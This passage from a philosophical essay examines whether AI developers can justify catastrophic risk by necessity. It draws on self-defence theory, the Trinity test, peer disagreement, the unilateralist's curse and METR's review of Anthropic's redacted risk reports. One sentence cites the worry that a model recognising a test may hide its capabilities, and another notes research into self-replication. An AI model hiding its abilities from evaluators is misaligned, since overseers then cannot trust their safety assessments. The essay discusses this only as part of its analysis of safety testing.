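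On a more moderate view, some reasonable mistakes wrong their victims and others don't. Bolinger (2021), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, bases this on each person's entitlement to a fair distribution of the risk of unjust harm. Social norms about which behaviour signals a threat help determine what is fair. A man who waves a realistic toy gun in a bank might then have no complaint if a guard shoots him. The twin presumably would have a complaint, because ringing a doorbell doesn't signal a threat.

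### Permission by the evidence, redress by the facts

The evidence seems to settle whether the homeowner may defend herself, but the twin still seems to have been wronged through bad luck. A compromise is to let the evidence determine whether an act is permissible, and the facts determine whether its victim may complain, claim compensation or resist.

Helen Frowe defended a version of this in 2010, as van der Vossen explains. She distinguishes "the justness of inflicting a harm" from the justness of the harm itself. The homeowner may attack because she reasonably believes she will otherwise die, but the twin isn't liable, because he was harmless. Rivera-López and Venezia are also open to permissibility depending on evidence in some contexts, but they insist that liability never does.

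The compromise resembles a lesser-evil justification, except that the homeowner achieves no greater good by attacking the twin. Defenders of the compromise therefore have to say that reasonable ignorance can make an act permissible even when no good outweighs the victim's right.

Van der Vossen thinks this breaks the connection between rights and duties. If the twin has a right that the homeowner not attack him, she has a duty not to attack him, and adding that she may do so is contradictory. One can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing the two senses of "may". The twin's right and the homeowner's duty depend on the facts, while her permission depends on her evidence. Van der Vossen's deeper complaint is that such a right has no practical use, because it doesn't forbid any attack that his own view allows.

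That complaint is overstated in ordinary cases, because the twin's right benefits him even if it doesn't stop the homeowner. It gives him grounds to fight back, gives passers-by grounds to help him, and gives him a claim against the homeowner if he survives with an injury.

People can have a claim to compensation without being permitted to resist by force, as when the state demolishes their houses to build a road. In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) separates a right from its usual "perks", such as standing to complain or claim compensation. On Clark's view, a bluffer who points an unloaded gun keeps his right not to be harmed but loses these perks if someone shoots him. The twin and the public haven't bluffed anyone, so there is no comparable reason for them to lose theirs.

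Philosophers disagree most about the right to resist. If an engineer really is saving five people by diverting a trolley towards a workman, Steinhoff thinks the workman may kill the engineer in self-defence. McMahan thinks the workman may only do something harmless, such as jamming the switch by remote control. Frowe thinks the workman may not do even that, because morality requires the engineer to save the five. The case for resistance is much stronger when the five are dummies, since resisting then leads to no innocent deaths except, perhaps, the engineer's. But the workman usually won't know that they are dummies.

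The compromise may also not extend to developers. Frowe lets evidence settle whether an act is permissible only in self-defence, because it is urgent and leaves no time for "deliberation or investigation". Van der Vossen objects that people often have plenty of time to consider defensive force, as when a government plans a preventive war. If he is right, urgency can't explain why self-defence should be treated differently. But on Frowe's own account, a company that plans its work over months can't use her compromise to justify it.

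### When nobody is left to complain

Even if the compromise extends to developers, it works badly for catastrophic risks, because most of the protection it gives victims comes after the mistake. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to complain, or to pay or receive compensation. If it killed hundreds of millions of people, there would be survivors, but no company could pay the victims' families anything close to adequate compensation.

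McMahan's principle has the same difficulty. We can shift a harm from a pedestrian to a driver while the car is still veering across the road, but we can't shift the deaths of millions of people onto the company that caused them. At most, we could burden the company beforehand, for instance by making it pay for precautions or accept delays.

The right to resist is the only remedy people can use before a catastrophe. But if it depends on the facts, nobody will know in time whether they have it. The company will think its project is necessary, its opponents will think it is reckless, and both will have to judge by the evidence. Resistance also has to be necessary. People can oppose a dangerous project through courts, regulators and elections, so violence against developers would be unnecessary as well as wrong on other grounds.

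Van der Vossen's complaint is therefore much stronger here than in the case of the twin. If a developer may proceed whenever its evidence is good enough, a factual right not to die in a catastrophe gives people little protection. Their protection depends almost entirely on how good the evidence has to be.

### Risks that never come to anything

A developer might instead offer something in advance, such as a payment, to everyone it endangers. But it would owe them this only if endangering people in itself wrongs or harms them. We face the same question if a developer takes an unnecessary risk and nothing goes wrong.

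Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam. Adam is on the pavement and never notices her. Rowe says that Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, and that whether she also harms him is a further question. Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani have argued that imposing a risk can itself be a harm. Oberdiek's idea is roughly that risks take away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker has fewer safe ways across it, even if she misses them all.

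The opposing argument is that Adam's life goes exactly as it would have if Beth had taken a taxi. If rights depend on the facts, it is hard to see how she could have violated his right not to be killed, since she was never going to kill him. Van der Vossen likewise says that a hitman whose gun jams doesn't violate his target's right to life. McMahan objected to talk of risk in the revolver case on similar grounds.

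A right against all risk would also forbid ordinary activities such as careful driving. Tort law, which deals with compensation for private wrongs, reflects some of these doubts. According to the legal review journal Jotwell, the main theories of tort that aren't based on consequences require a defendant to have violated the claimant's rights before he owes compensation. *Fairchild*, an English asbestos case, is hard to explain under these theories because the claimant couldn't prove that any particular defendant had violated those rights. One proposed solution is to base liability on wrongfully increasing risk.

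Neither of the main objections is decisive. As van der Vossen adds in a footnote, the hitman may violate a different right, a right not to face the danger of being shot. And people could have a right against unjustified risks only, a right that careful drivers would respect and Beth would not.

Catastrophic risk gives us a further reason to accept such a right. If risks wrong people only when they materialise, a company that risks human extinction wrongs nobody unless extinction follows, and then its victims are dead. This would mean that no living person could ever look back and truthfully say that the company had wronged her by taking the risk, however reckless it was, and that is very hard to believe.

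*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* suggests what the wrong might be. To explain why courts hesitate to hold people liable on statistics alone, it argues that people have a right to security. This right requires anyone who risks harming them to have a "disposition of concern" that guards against wrongful harm. A court that ignores the possibility of innocence makes defendants wrongfully insecure, apparently even those who get the right verdict.

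We can apply this to two AI companies that run the same risk on the same evidence and cause no harm. One looked for safer options and would have stopped if it had found one. The other never looked and would have gone ahead regardless. The public was equally lucky in both cases, but only the second company made people's safety depend on there being no reason to change course.

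## Whose evidence counts and how much must be gathered first

The company that never looked for safer options had the same evidence as the company that did. If we judge only by that evidence, running the risk was equally necessary for both. So the evidence-relative standard needs to specify which evidence counts and how much of it people must gather before they act. Lazar's appeal to a reasonable agent leaves both points open.

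Suppose pressure is rising in a tank at a chemical plant. Vera, the night manager, has twenty minutes to prevent an explosion that would kill dozens of people in the village next door. She can prevent it by venting the gas, but this will make some villagers seriously ill. Her instruments and manual show no other way. A colleague at home could tell her over the phone how to pump the gas into an empty spare tank. But an inspection report, in an office she can't get into at night, shows that the spare tank has corroded and would probably burst. The villagers have only the plant's published safety plan, which describes a burner that destroys excess gas harmlessly. Vera knows the burner broke last month, but the company hasn't told the village.

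| Whose evidence | Best alternative to venting | Is venting necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| What Vera has | None | Yes |
| What she could get with a phone call | Pump the gas into the spare tank | No |
| What the company holds | None, because the spare tank would burst | Yes |
| What is public | Use the burner | No |

The verdict changes at every step, so adding evidence doesn't always make the standard stricter. The verdict also depends on whom we are judging. Vera should make the call, because it takes a minute and could spare the villagers. If she then pumps the gas into the spare tank and the tank bursts, she has still acted correctly, since she couldn't have read the report that night. But the company had the report and could have left a copy in the control room. If we judged companies only by what the person in charge knew, they could improve their record by keeping bad news from that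 person. The European Court of Human Rights avoided this problem in *McCann* by judging the planners as well as the soldiers.

Information is often scattered across a company. One engineer may know that a test failed, while another knows what the failure implies. It seems fair to count as the company's evidence whatever it could have pieced together with an effort that matched the stakes.

### Does the standard reward ignorance?

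One objection is that people who know of fewer alternatives can more easily show that what they did was necessary. If Defender suspects there is a button under his desk but doesn't look because he would rather shoot, his ignorance seems to make the killing permissible. A company could similarly avoid running any test that might reveal a danger.

The usual reply is that people have a duty to investigate, which grows with the stakes. Under the earlier weights, Defender's death counts as 100 units of harm and Attacker's as 30. Suppose a quick search has a one-in-five chance of finding a harmless way to stop Attacker, but raises Defender's risk of death by three percentage points. The search prevents 6 units of expected harm and adds 3, so he should search. If the chance of finding a harmless way is only one in twenty, the search prevents just 1.5 units and he may shoot straight away. But if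 the shot would also cripple a bystander, which counts as another 40 units, he should make even the one-in-twenty search, because it prevents 3.5 units and still adds only 3.

When millions of lives are at stake, a small chance of finding a safer option can justify a long and expensive search. But delay can also become more harmful if people are dying from something the technology would prevent.

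The better way to build this duty into the standard seems to be to judge Defender's decision not to search as a separate act, by the evidence he had when he made it. That decision was wrong whether or not there was a button. I prefer this approach because it explains what the company that never looked did wrong, even though it caused no harm. We could instead count whatever a proper search would have revealed as part of Defender's evidence, but then the verdict depends on what there was to find, and a man who refuses to search will pass if there happens to be no button.

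The duty to investigate depends on having some reason to do so. Someone who ignores every warning may never learn enough to see that he should investigate, in which case his mistake was ignoring the first warning. AI developers have had a reason to investigate, since some of their own leaders, including Amodei, have warned publicly about the dangers.

### Getting rid of the safer option

Judging Defender's failure to search separately from his shooting still leaves open whether he may shoot once his time has run out and he in fact has no other means of defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which ignorance plays no part. Villain is trying to kill Victim, who has a Taser and a gun. Victim destroys the Taser, so he can now save himself only by shooting Villain dead. He seems unlikely to satisfy the necessity condition, since he himself removed the alternative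 to killing.

Daniel Schwartz (2020), in *Necessity Historically Considered*, argues that Victim must choose the least harmful defence that was available when he first had good reason to presume that an attack was coming, which may be long before it happens. If he knows that Villain will probably attack him today and deliberately leaves the Taser at home, he seems to violate the necessity condition, just as he would by destroying the Taser. This is less plausible the harder it is to keep the safer option available, since nobody has to carry a Taser everywhere for life.

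Even so, Schwartz doesn't think Victim must now let Villain murder him. He distinguishes excessive harm, which is unnecessary but achieves something valuable, from wanton harm, which achieves nothing valuable. Shooting Villain would be excessive, whereas Villain's attack is wanton. Schwartz thinks excessive harm is generally less bad, so Victim can have a lesser-evil justification for shooting.

Jonas Haeg rejects this explanation in *Necessity Over Time* (2025). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Victim could permissibly kill several culpable attackers after destroying his Taser, even though their deaths would not be the lesser evil. He also thinks other people have no more reason to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence.

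Haeg instead distinguishes historical necessity, which takes into account how a defender's earlier choices reduced his options, from ahistorical necessity, which ignores this. He applies the ahistorical test to defence against culpable attackers, so Victim may shoot Villain. He applies the historical test to defence against people who aren't culpable, such as the careful driver who had lost control of her car. If the pedestrian had thrown away a harmless way of stopping her, this would count against him. Haeg thinks failing the historical test makes defence harder to justify, but not always wrong.

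This is a sensible place to draw the line. Villain can hardly complain that his victim should have come better equipped, but the driver can. People who threaten nobody have an even stronger complaint. The villagers can say that the chemical company should have repaired its burner, and the public could make a similar complaint against an AI developer that neglected safety research for years and then claimed that a risky system was the safest it could build.

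The neglectful company should still vent the gas, because otherwise the explosion will kill villagers who had no part in its neglect. Victim's case is different because, if we forbid Victim to shoot, the person who dies is the one who destroyed the Taser. The company is still responsible for the illness that venting causes. An AI developer could make the same argument if the danger it hoped to avert were real and nothing safer could now avert it. It would have to accept responsibility for the lack of safer options, and its record would be a reason to let somebody else decide.

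Sometimes a person creates the threat as well as the lack of options. In a case from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Enemy insults Rival's mother to provoke Rival into attacking him, and can then avoid a punch only by punching first. Kimberly Ferzan argues that Enemy may not do so, because he engineered the need for force. A developer that says it must build AI because its rivals are racing would be in Enemy's position if it had started the race to get an excuse to build. More likely, a developer merely foresaw that its progress would spur the others on. That is less bad than what Enemy did, but under Article 25's rule for states, contributing to the situation is enough to lose the plea of necessity.

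### The Trinity test

The Trinity nuclear test of July 1945 shows how hard it can be to decide when to stop investigating. The physicists already expected that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but Häggström recounts that three of them studied the question more closely because the stakes were so high. In their report, they called for further work, partly because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" for their argument. The report is dated 1946, after the test, but the evidence can hardly have been better the year before.

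If necessity is judged by the facts, there was no risk of ignition for the necessity condition to restrict, even if nobody had done any calculations. Judged by their beliefs, the people in charge were justified if they sincerely thought that the test was needed and that the chance of ignition was too small to matter, whether or not anyone had checked. On Steinhoff's mixed standard, their belief that the atmosphere was safe was true, so the only remaining question is whether it was justified.

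That depends on the evidence, and on how going ahead in July compared with waiting. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so the expected death toll was 2,300 if the evidence supported a one-in-a-million chance of ignition, and 2.3 million if it supported one in a thousand. Suppose another month's work would have settled the question. The war with Japan was killing far more than 2,300 people a month, so if the test brought the end of the war closer, a delay would have been hard to justify at the lower figure but easy to justify at the higher one. These sums leave out everyone who might have been born later. Häggström also warns against relying too heavily on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, though he thinks we should take them very seriously.

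The evidence-relative verdict therefore depends on how small a chance the physicists' calculations supported, and how far they could trust those calculations without good experiments. This leaves the case open, but the people in charge could have examined the question before the test, while the project's secrecy prevented the public from doing so.

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, but that further research was needed. It released the model anyway. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, but this doesn't show that OpenAI had investigated enough.

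More testing may not settle such questions. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. A failed test still reveals a danger, so he goes too far in concluding that the tests are, strictly speaking, useless. But passing is weaker evidence of safety, and a developer that has run every test it can think of must still account for the remaining uncertainty. Häggström thinks the burden is on developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

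### Evidence the public cannot inspect

AI companies also keep much of their evidence private, including evidence about how much AI is speeding up their own research. Any developer that claims it must go ahead needs this information, because the speed of research affects how soon dangerous systems could arrive and how much time remains to find safer options.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet doubling its speed. Meanwhile, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating the question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed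 internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

The findings appeared in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

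Readers can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it listed important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's statement that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

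METR had also read a private version of the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

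The public statement may have been literally true, but it would have left readers more confident than the company was that research was not yet moving twice as fast. As at the chemical plant, the published evidence and the company's own evidence supported different conclusions.

METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report also depended substantially on non-public evidence. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable, however. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents they used internally. Apart from redactions that METR noted in the report, none of them withheld anything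 important to its conclusions.

The hidden evidence may not be reassuring. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the case for acceleration is stronger than the one it could publish. Full disclosure would not have ended the argument, however, because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some private evidence is also weak. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

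In one sense, a claim of necessity can rest on evidence that the people at risk can't inspect. The company's inspection report supports venting the gas whether or not the villagers have read it. If only public evidence counted, a company that discovered a danger it couldn't safely describe would have to act as if it had discovered nothing.

But the villagers have no good reason to take the company's word for it, because a company with no report could make the same claim as one with a sound secret report, and both have an interest in making it. The International Court of Justice had a similar concern when it held that Hungary was not the sole judge of whether it could plead necessity. If a developer needs a lesser-evil justification for endangering the public, someone else should be able to check that it has one.

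Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger. That is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but it doesn't rule out showing it in confidence to a body that acts for the public. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. METR's investigation provided only limited outside scrutiny. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and decide which non-public details METR could publish. A public inspector would need the power to demand documents and act on what it found.

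Secrecy matters less when the private evidence favours caution. A company that learns its system is more dangerous than people think can stop building it without showing anyone the evidence, because stopping exposes nobody to the system. If it goes ahead on private evidence, it asks other people to risk their lives on evidence they can't see.

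## How to judge necessity when informed people disagree about the probabilities

People who share all their evidence can still disagree about what it shows. Suppose that Vera, the night manager at the chemical plant, now has two ways to prevent the explosion. Venting the gas is certain to work, but the illness it causes in the village counts as 10 units of harm. Cooling the tank with water harms nobody but might fail, and an explosion counts as 100 units. On these figures, venting is necessary if cooling has more than a 10 per cent chance of failing. Vera puts the chance at 20 per cent, but Omar, an equally experienced engineer who has studied the same readings, puts it at 4 per cent.

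Vera and Omar can both admit they don't know who is right, but somebody still has to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication would be better for her patient. She can suspend judgement, but while she does, the patient goes without surgery. Vera could act on her own estimate, move it towards Omar's, use the most cautious estimate a reasonable person could hold, or leave the decision to a fair procedure.

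### Acting on your own estimate

The best argument for letting Vera act on her own estimate is that the evidence may not single out one correct probability. Titelbaum and Kopec argue in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently* that evidence usually supports a conclusion only relative to a method of reasoning, and that several methods are rational. Many Bayesians, who model learning as updating initial probabilities on new evidence, similarly hold that two rational people can start from different probabilities and so reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If so, Omar's different figure would not be a sign that Vera has made a mistake.

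Other philosophers accept the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence makes only one level of confidence in a given claim rational. Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend it by arguing that we call beliefs rational partly to show people whose opinions to defer to, and that this practice fits badly with the idea that conflicting beliefs can be equally rational. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, finds the thesis hard to believe about precise probabilities. If I give a hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and you give it slightly less, it seems excessive to insist that one of us is unreasonable.

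But even if several estimates are rational, Vera may not be entitled to act on hers. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two doctors who have discussed a seriously ill patient as thoroughly as they can. One gives a theory about the illness a 65 per cent chance of being true because it is simple. The other gives it 35 per cent because a rival theory seems to fit the data better. The simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that the other estimate is just as well supported and prescribe the treatment anyway.

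The villagers could make the same complaint about Vera. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that someone who thinks several methods are rational may deny that she needs a reason to prefer her own. That might adequately defend her belief, but people who harm others owe them a reason, and "this is how I happen to weigh evidence" is a weak one.

### Necessary on every estimate or on some

The uniqueness thesis doesn't require evidence to fix an exact probability in every case. Christensen mentions the view that the one rational response to thin evidence is a range of probabilities. Suppose the readings support any figure from 4 to 20 per cent. Venting is then necessary on some estimates in the range but not on others, so whether it is "necessary on the evidence" depends on whether that phrase means necessary on every estimate or on at least one. Lazar's appeal to a reasonable agent doesn't settle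 which meaning to use, because reasonable agents could judge either way here.

If one favourable estimate is enough, poor evidence gives people more freedom to harm others. The less anyone knows about the tank, the wider the range of estimates and the easier it is to find one that supports venting. If every estimate has to support venting, poor evidence makes harm harder to justify, but it can also stop people from preventing disasters. If the range ran from 9 to 60 per cent, Vera would have to rely on cooling because of the very lowest estimates, even though nearly all the others support venting.

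The right standard of necessity probably depends on who will be harmed. If a culpable attacker leaves Defender only a second to choose, it seems enough that killing her is necessary on some reasonable estimate, since she is to blame for his having to guess. People who threaten nobody can ask for a stricter standard, which could require that the act be necessary on all, or nearly all, of the estimates the evidence supports. This would be in keeping with the wide margin that a lesser-evil justification needs.

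The range excludes unreasonable estimates, even sincerely held ones. People will disagree about which estimates are reasonable, but that is a narrower question than which estimate is right.

### Moving towards the others

Christensen himself thinks Vera and Omar should each move a long way towards the other. In his best-known example, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. He works out in his head that each person owes 43 dollars, while a friend who has always been equally good at this gets 45. He thinks he should consider the two answers about equally likely, unless he or his friend was tired or had drunk more wine.

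Elga (2006) supports this with an argument in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won, though beforehand you each thought the other was an equally good judge. If you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you were right, then after many such disagreements you could conclude, without ever checking a result, that your friend had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that you should think the two of you equally likely to be right.

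Even if we give people equal weight, we still have to choose how to combine their numbers. The simplest method is to average them. For Vera and Omar this gives 12 per cent, so venting is necessary. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Vera's odds that cooling will fail are 1 to 4 and Omar's are 1 to 24, which gives pooled odds of about 1 to 9.8, or 9.3 per cent, so venting is unnecessary. The two methods diverge much further when people disagree about very small probabilities. If one person says 10 per cent and another says 0.001 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent and the geometric method gives about 0.1 per cent. The ordinary average stays close to half the higher figure however small the lower one is, while the geometric estimate keeps falling the more confidently the second person dismisses the danger.

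Any pooled estimate can also count the same opinion several times. If ten engineers side with Vera only because they have read her report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

Kelly rejects the equal weight view altogether. Suppose the readings support 4 per cent, and Vera has misread them. If both engineers have to split the difference, Omar must move as far as she does, although he read them correctly. Kelly also describes two people who misjudge evidence that supports a probability of only 0.3. One says 0.7 and the other 0.9, so they compromise on 0.8. It is hard to believe that compromising makes 0.8 reasonable. If all the AI companies made similar mistakes, their agreement wouldn't make their shared estimate reasonable either.

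Kelly thinks that even people who are right should take disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently judges it unsound. She should become less confident, because their judgments are evidence, though misleading, that she made a mistake. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and what others concluded from it, and those conclusions count for more as more people reach them independently.

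This seems the best fit with an evidence-relative standard, on which necessity depends on what the evidence supports. Once Omar has told Vera his estimate, it is part of her evidence, and if she ignores it she isn't judging by the evidence she has. But the readings still matter even after two people have given opinions about them.

A more practical objection is that people who disagree about important matters seldom regard each other as equals. Elga accepts this and gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own. Similarly, people who disagree about the danger of AI also tend to disagree about how fast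 the technology will improve and how well its developers can control it, so each side can find reasons to discount the other's opinion.

Elga still says we should listen to our critics' arguments with an open mind. He also thinks that if Ann sets aside all her views on the cluster of questions, there may be no fact about how reliable she considers Beth. But then she has no independent reason to rank herself above Beth either. That may matter little for what Ann believes, but it matters a great deal if she wants to impose a risk on people who agree with Beth.

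### Estimates that suit the people who make them

Elga's rule takes the circumstances of a disagreement into account. If hot weather muddles your friend but not you, and you disagree on a hot day, you can be fairly confident that the mistake is hers. A financial interest can matter in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists experts' interests and biases among the evidence novices can use to decide which experts to trust.

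Suppose that cooling the tank would ruin its contents and cost Vera her bonus. Suppose also that a disinterested engineer would call venting necessary in 90 per cent of the cases where it is and 10 per cent of the cases where it isn't, while someone in Vera's position would call it necessary in 95 per cent of the cases where it is and 50 per cent of the cases where it isn't. If we start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that venting is necessary, hearing the disinterested engineer call it necessary should raise our confidence to 90 per cent, but hearing the same from Vera should raise it only to about 66 per cent. If Vera calls venting *unnecessary*, we can trust her about as much as the disinterested engineer, because she is speaking against her own interest.

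Vera should adjust her confidence in her own judgement in the same way. Kelly points out that someone who knows he is drunk has reason to doubt his reasoning, even if it happens to be flawless. Similarly, people whose wealth and standing depend on building AI have reason to doubt a calculation that favours building it. Their sincerity doesn't remove that reason, since self-interest often works by changing what people sincerely believe.

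An interest makes an estimate less reliable, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Critics can have interests too, such as protecting a reputation built on warnings. It can also be hard to tell in which direction an interest biases an estimate. When a developer warns that its technology may be catastrophically dangerous, it seems to be speaking against its interest, but the warning also advertises how powerful the technology is.

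### Acting on the most cautious estimate

Vera might decide that she should be careful because a village is at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies a rule from ordinary safety practice to AI: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a strong argument for caution because people can accept it without agreeing on a probability, as long as they agree that the danger isn't negligible.

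Precautionary principles turn this idea into policy. Under a common version, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is already a general principle of international law. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

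The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a narrower anti-catastrophe principle for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators facing such risks may do best to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* illustrates the rule with an example from Stephen Gardiner. One option will either win you 100 dollars or get you shot, and the other will either win you 50 dollars or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the second option looks much more sensible.

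The example is persuasive partly because you give up so little. Gardiner follows John Rawls in recommending maximin when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they forgo, and would find the worst outcome of the alternative unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein points out that real disputes seldom meet the second condition, about gains. If we eliminated the worst outcomes that AI might cause, he says, we would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A society that paid to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe might have no money left to address dangers that were less severe but almost certain. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in special conditions.

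Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and what people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. AI is one of his examples. He also thinks probabilities are rarely completely unknown. If regulators know that the chance of disaster is between 1 and 5 per cent, for instance, they can use that range.

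Precaution gives much less guidance when every option might be catastrophic. Suppose some engineers think the vented gas could kill as many villagers as the explosion would. Vera should vent if she relies on the most cautious estimate of what cooling might do, but she should cool if she relies on the most cautious estimate of what venting might do. Maximin ranks the two options equally because their worst outcomes are equally bad. Sunstein makes this objection to universal precaution in *Paralyzing Principle*, where he says it would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". Similarly, advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but a world without it might suffer a pandemic that AI could have prevented.

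One response to the disagreement is to be more cautious about dangers we create than about dangers we fail to prevent. This fits the idea that harming people takes more justification than failing to save them. Vera would then use a high estimate of the harm from venting and a low estimate of the chance that cooling will fail. The rule makes good sense if venting would endanger one village to save another. It is harder to defend if the same villagers would be the victims either way, since they presumably want whatever gives them the best chance of surviving.

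Another way is to prefer the option that leaves more room to change course. If Vera can try cooling for ten minutes and still vent in time, she doesn't need to settle her disagreement with Omar yet. But delay isn't always safe, and if either choice could lead to an irreversible disaster, she has to compare the probabilities.

### When any one of several people can act

So far, only Vera has been able to vent the gas. Disagreement creates another problem when several people could each do something dangerous on their own. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such acts will happen too often if everyone follows their own judgement.

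Suppose five companies could each release a technology that would do more harm than good. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release to be worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 per cent. With twenty companies, it is about 88 per cent.

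None of the companies has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen. Their estimates may be accurate on average, but the company with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens. In the paper's model, each agent's estimate equals the act's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, there is about an even chance that at least one of four agents will act. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

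Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example that also involved a claim of necessity. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormously powerful chain reaction. He resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. This set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists may have made the same discovery and kept quiet, but their silence couldn't protect the secret once he had spoken.

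The paper's general remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, though this may not produce agreement and can be dangerous if the information itself is hazardous. They can also correct their own estimates. A company should estimate the release's value on the assumption that every other company has decided against it, since its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, a single agent should go ahead if the estimated value is above 0, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1.

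Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". It can mean following existing laws, holding a majority vote, or acting only if you think a majority would approve. In 1974, for example, many American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They did so at a conference at Asilomar the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work.

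The table compares three decision rules for the five companies, assuming that each company also has an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting a worthwhile act.

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a worthwhile act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

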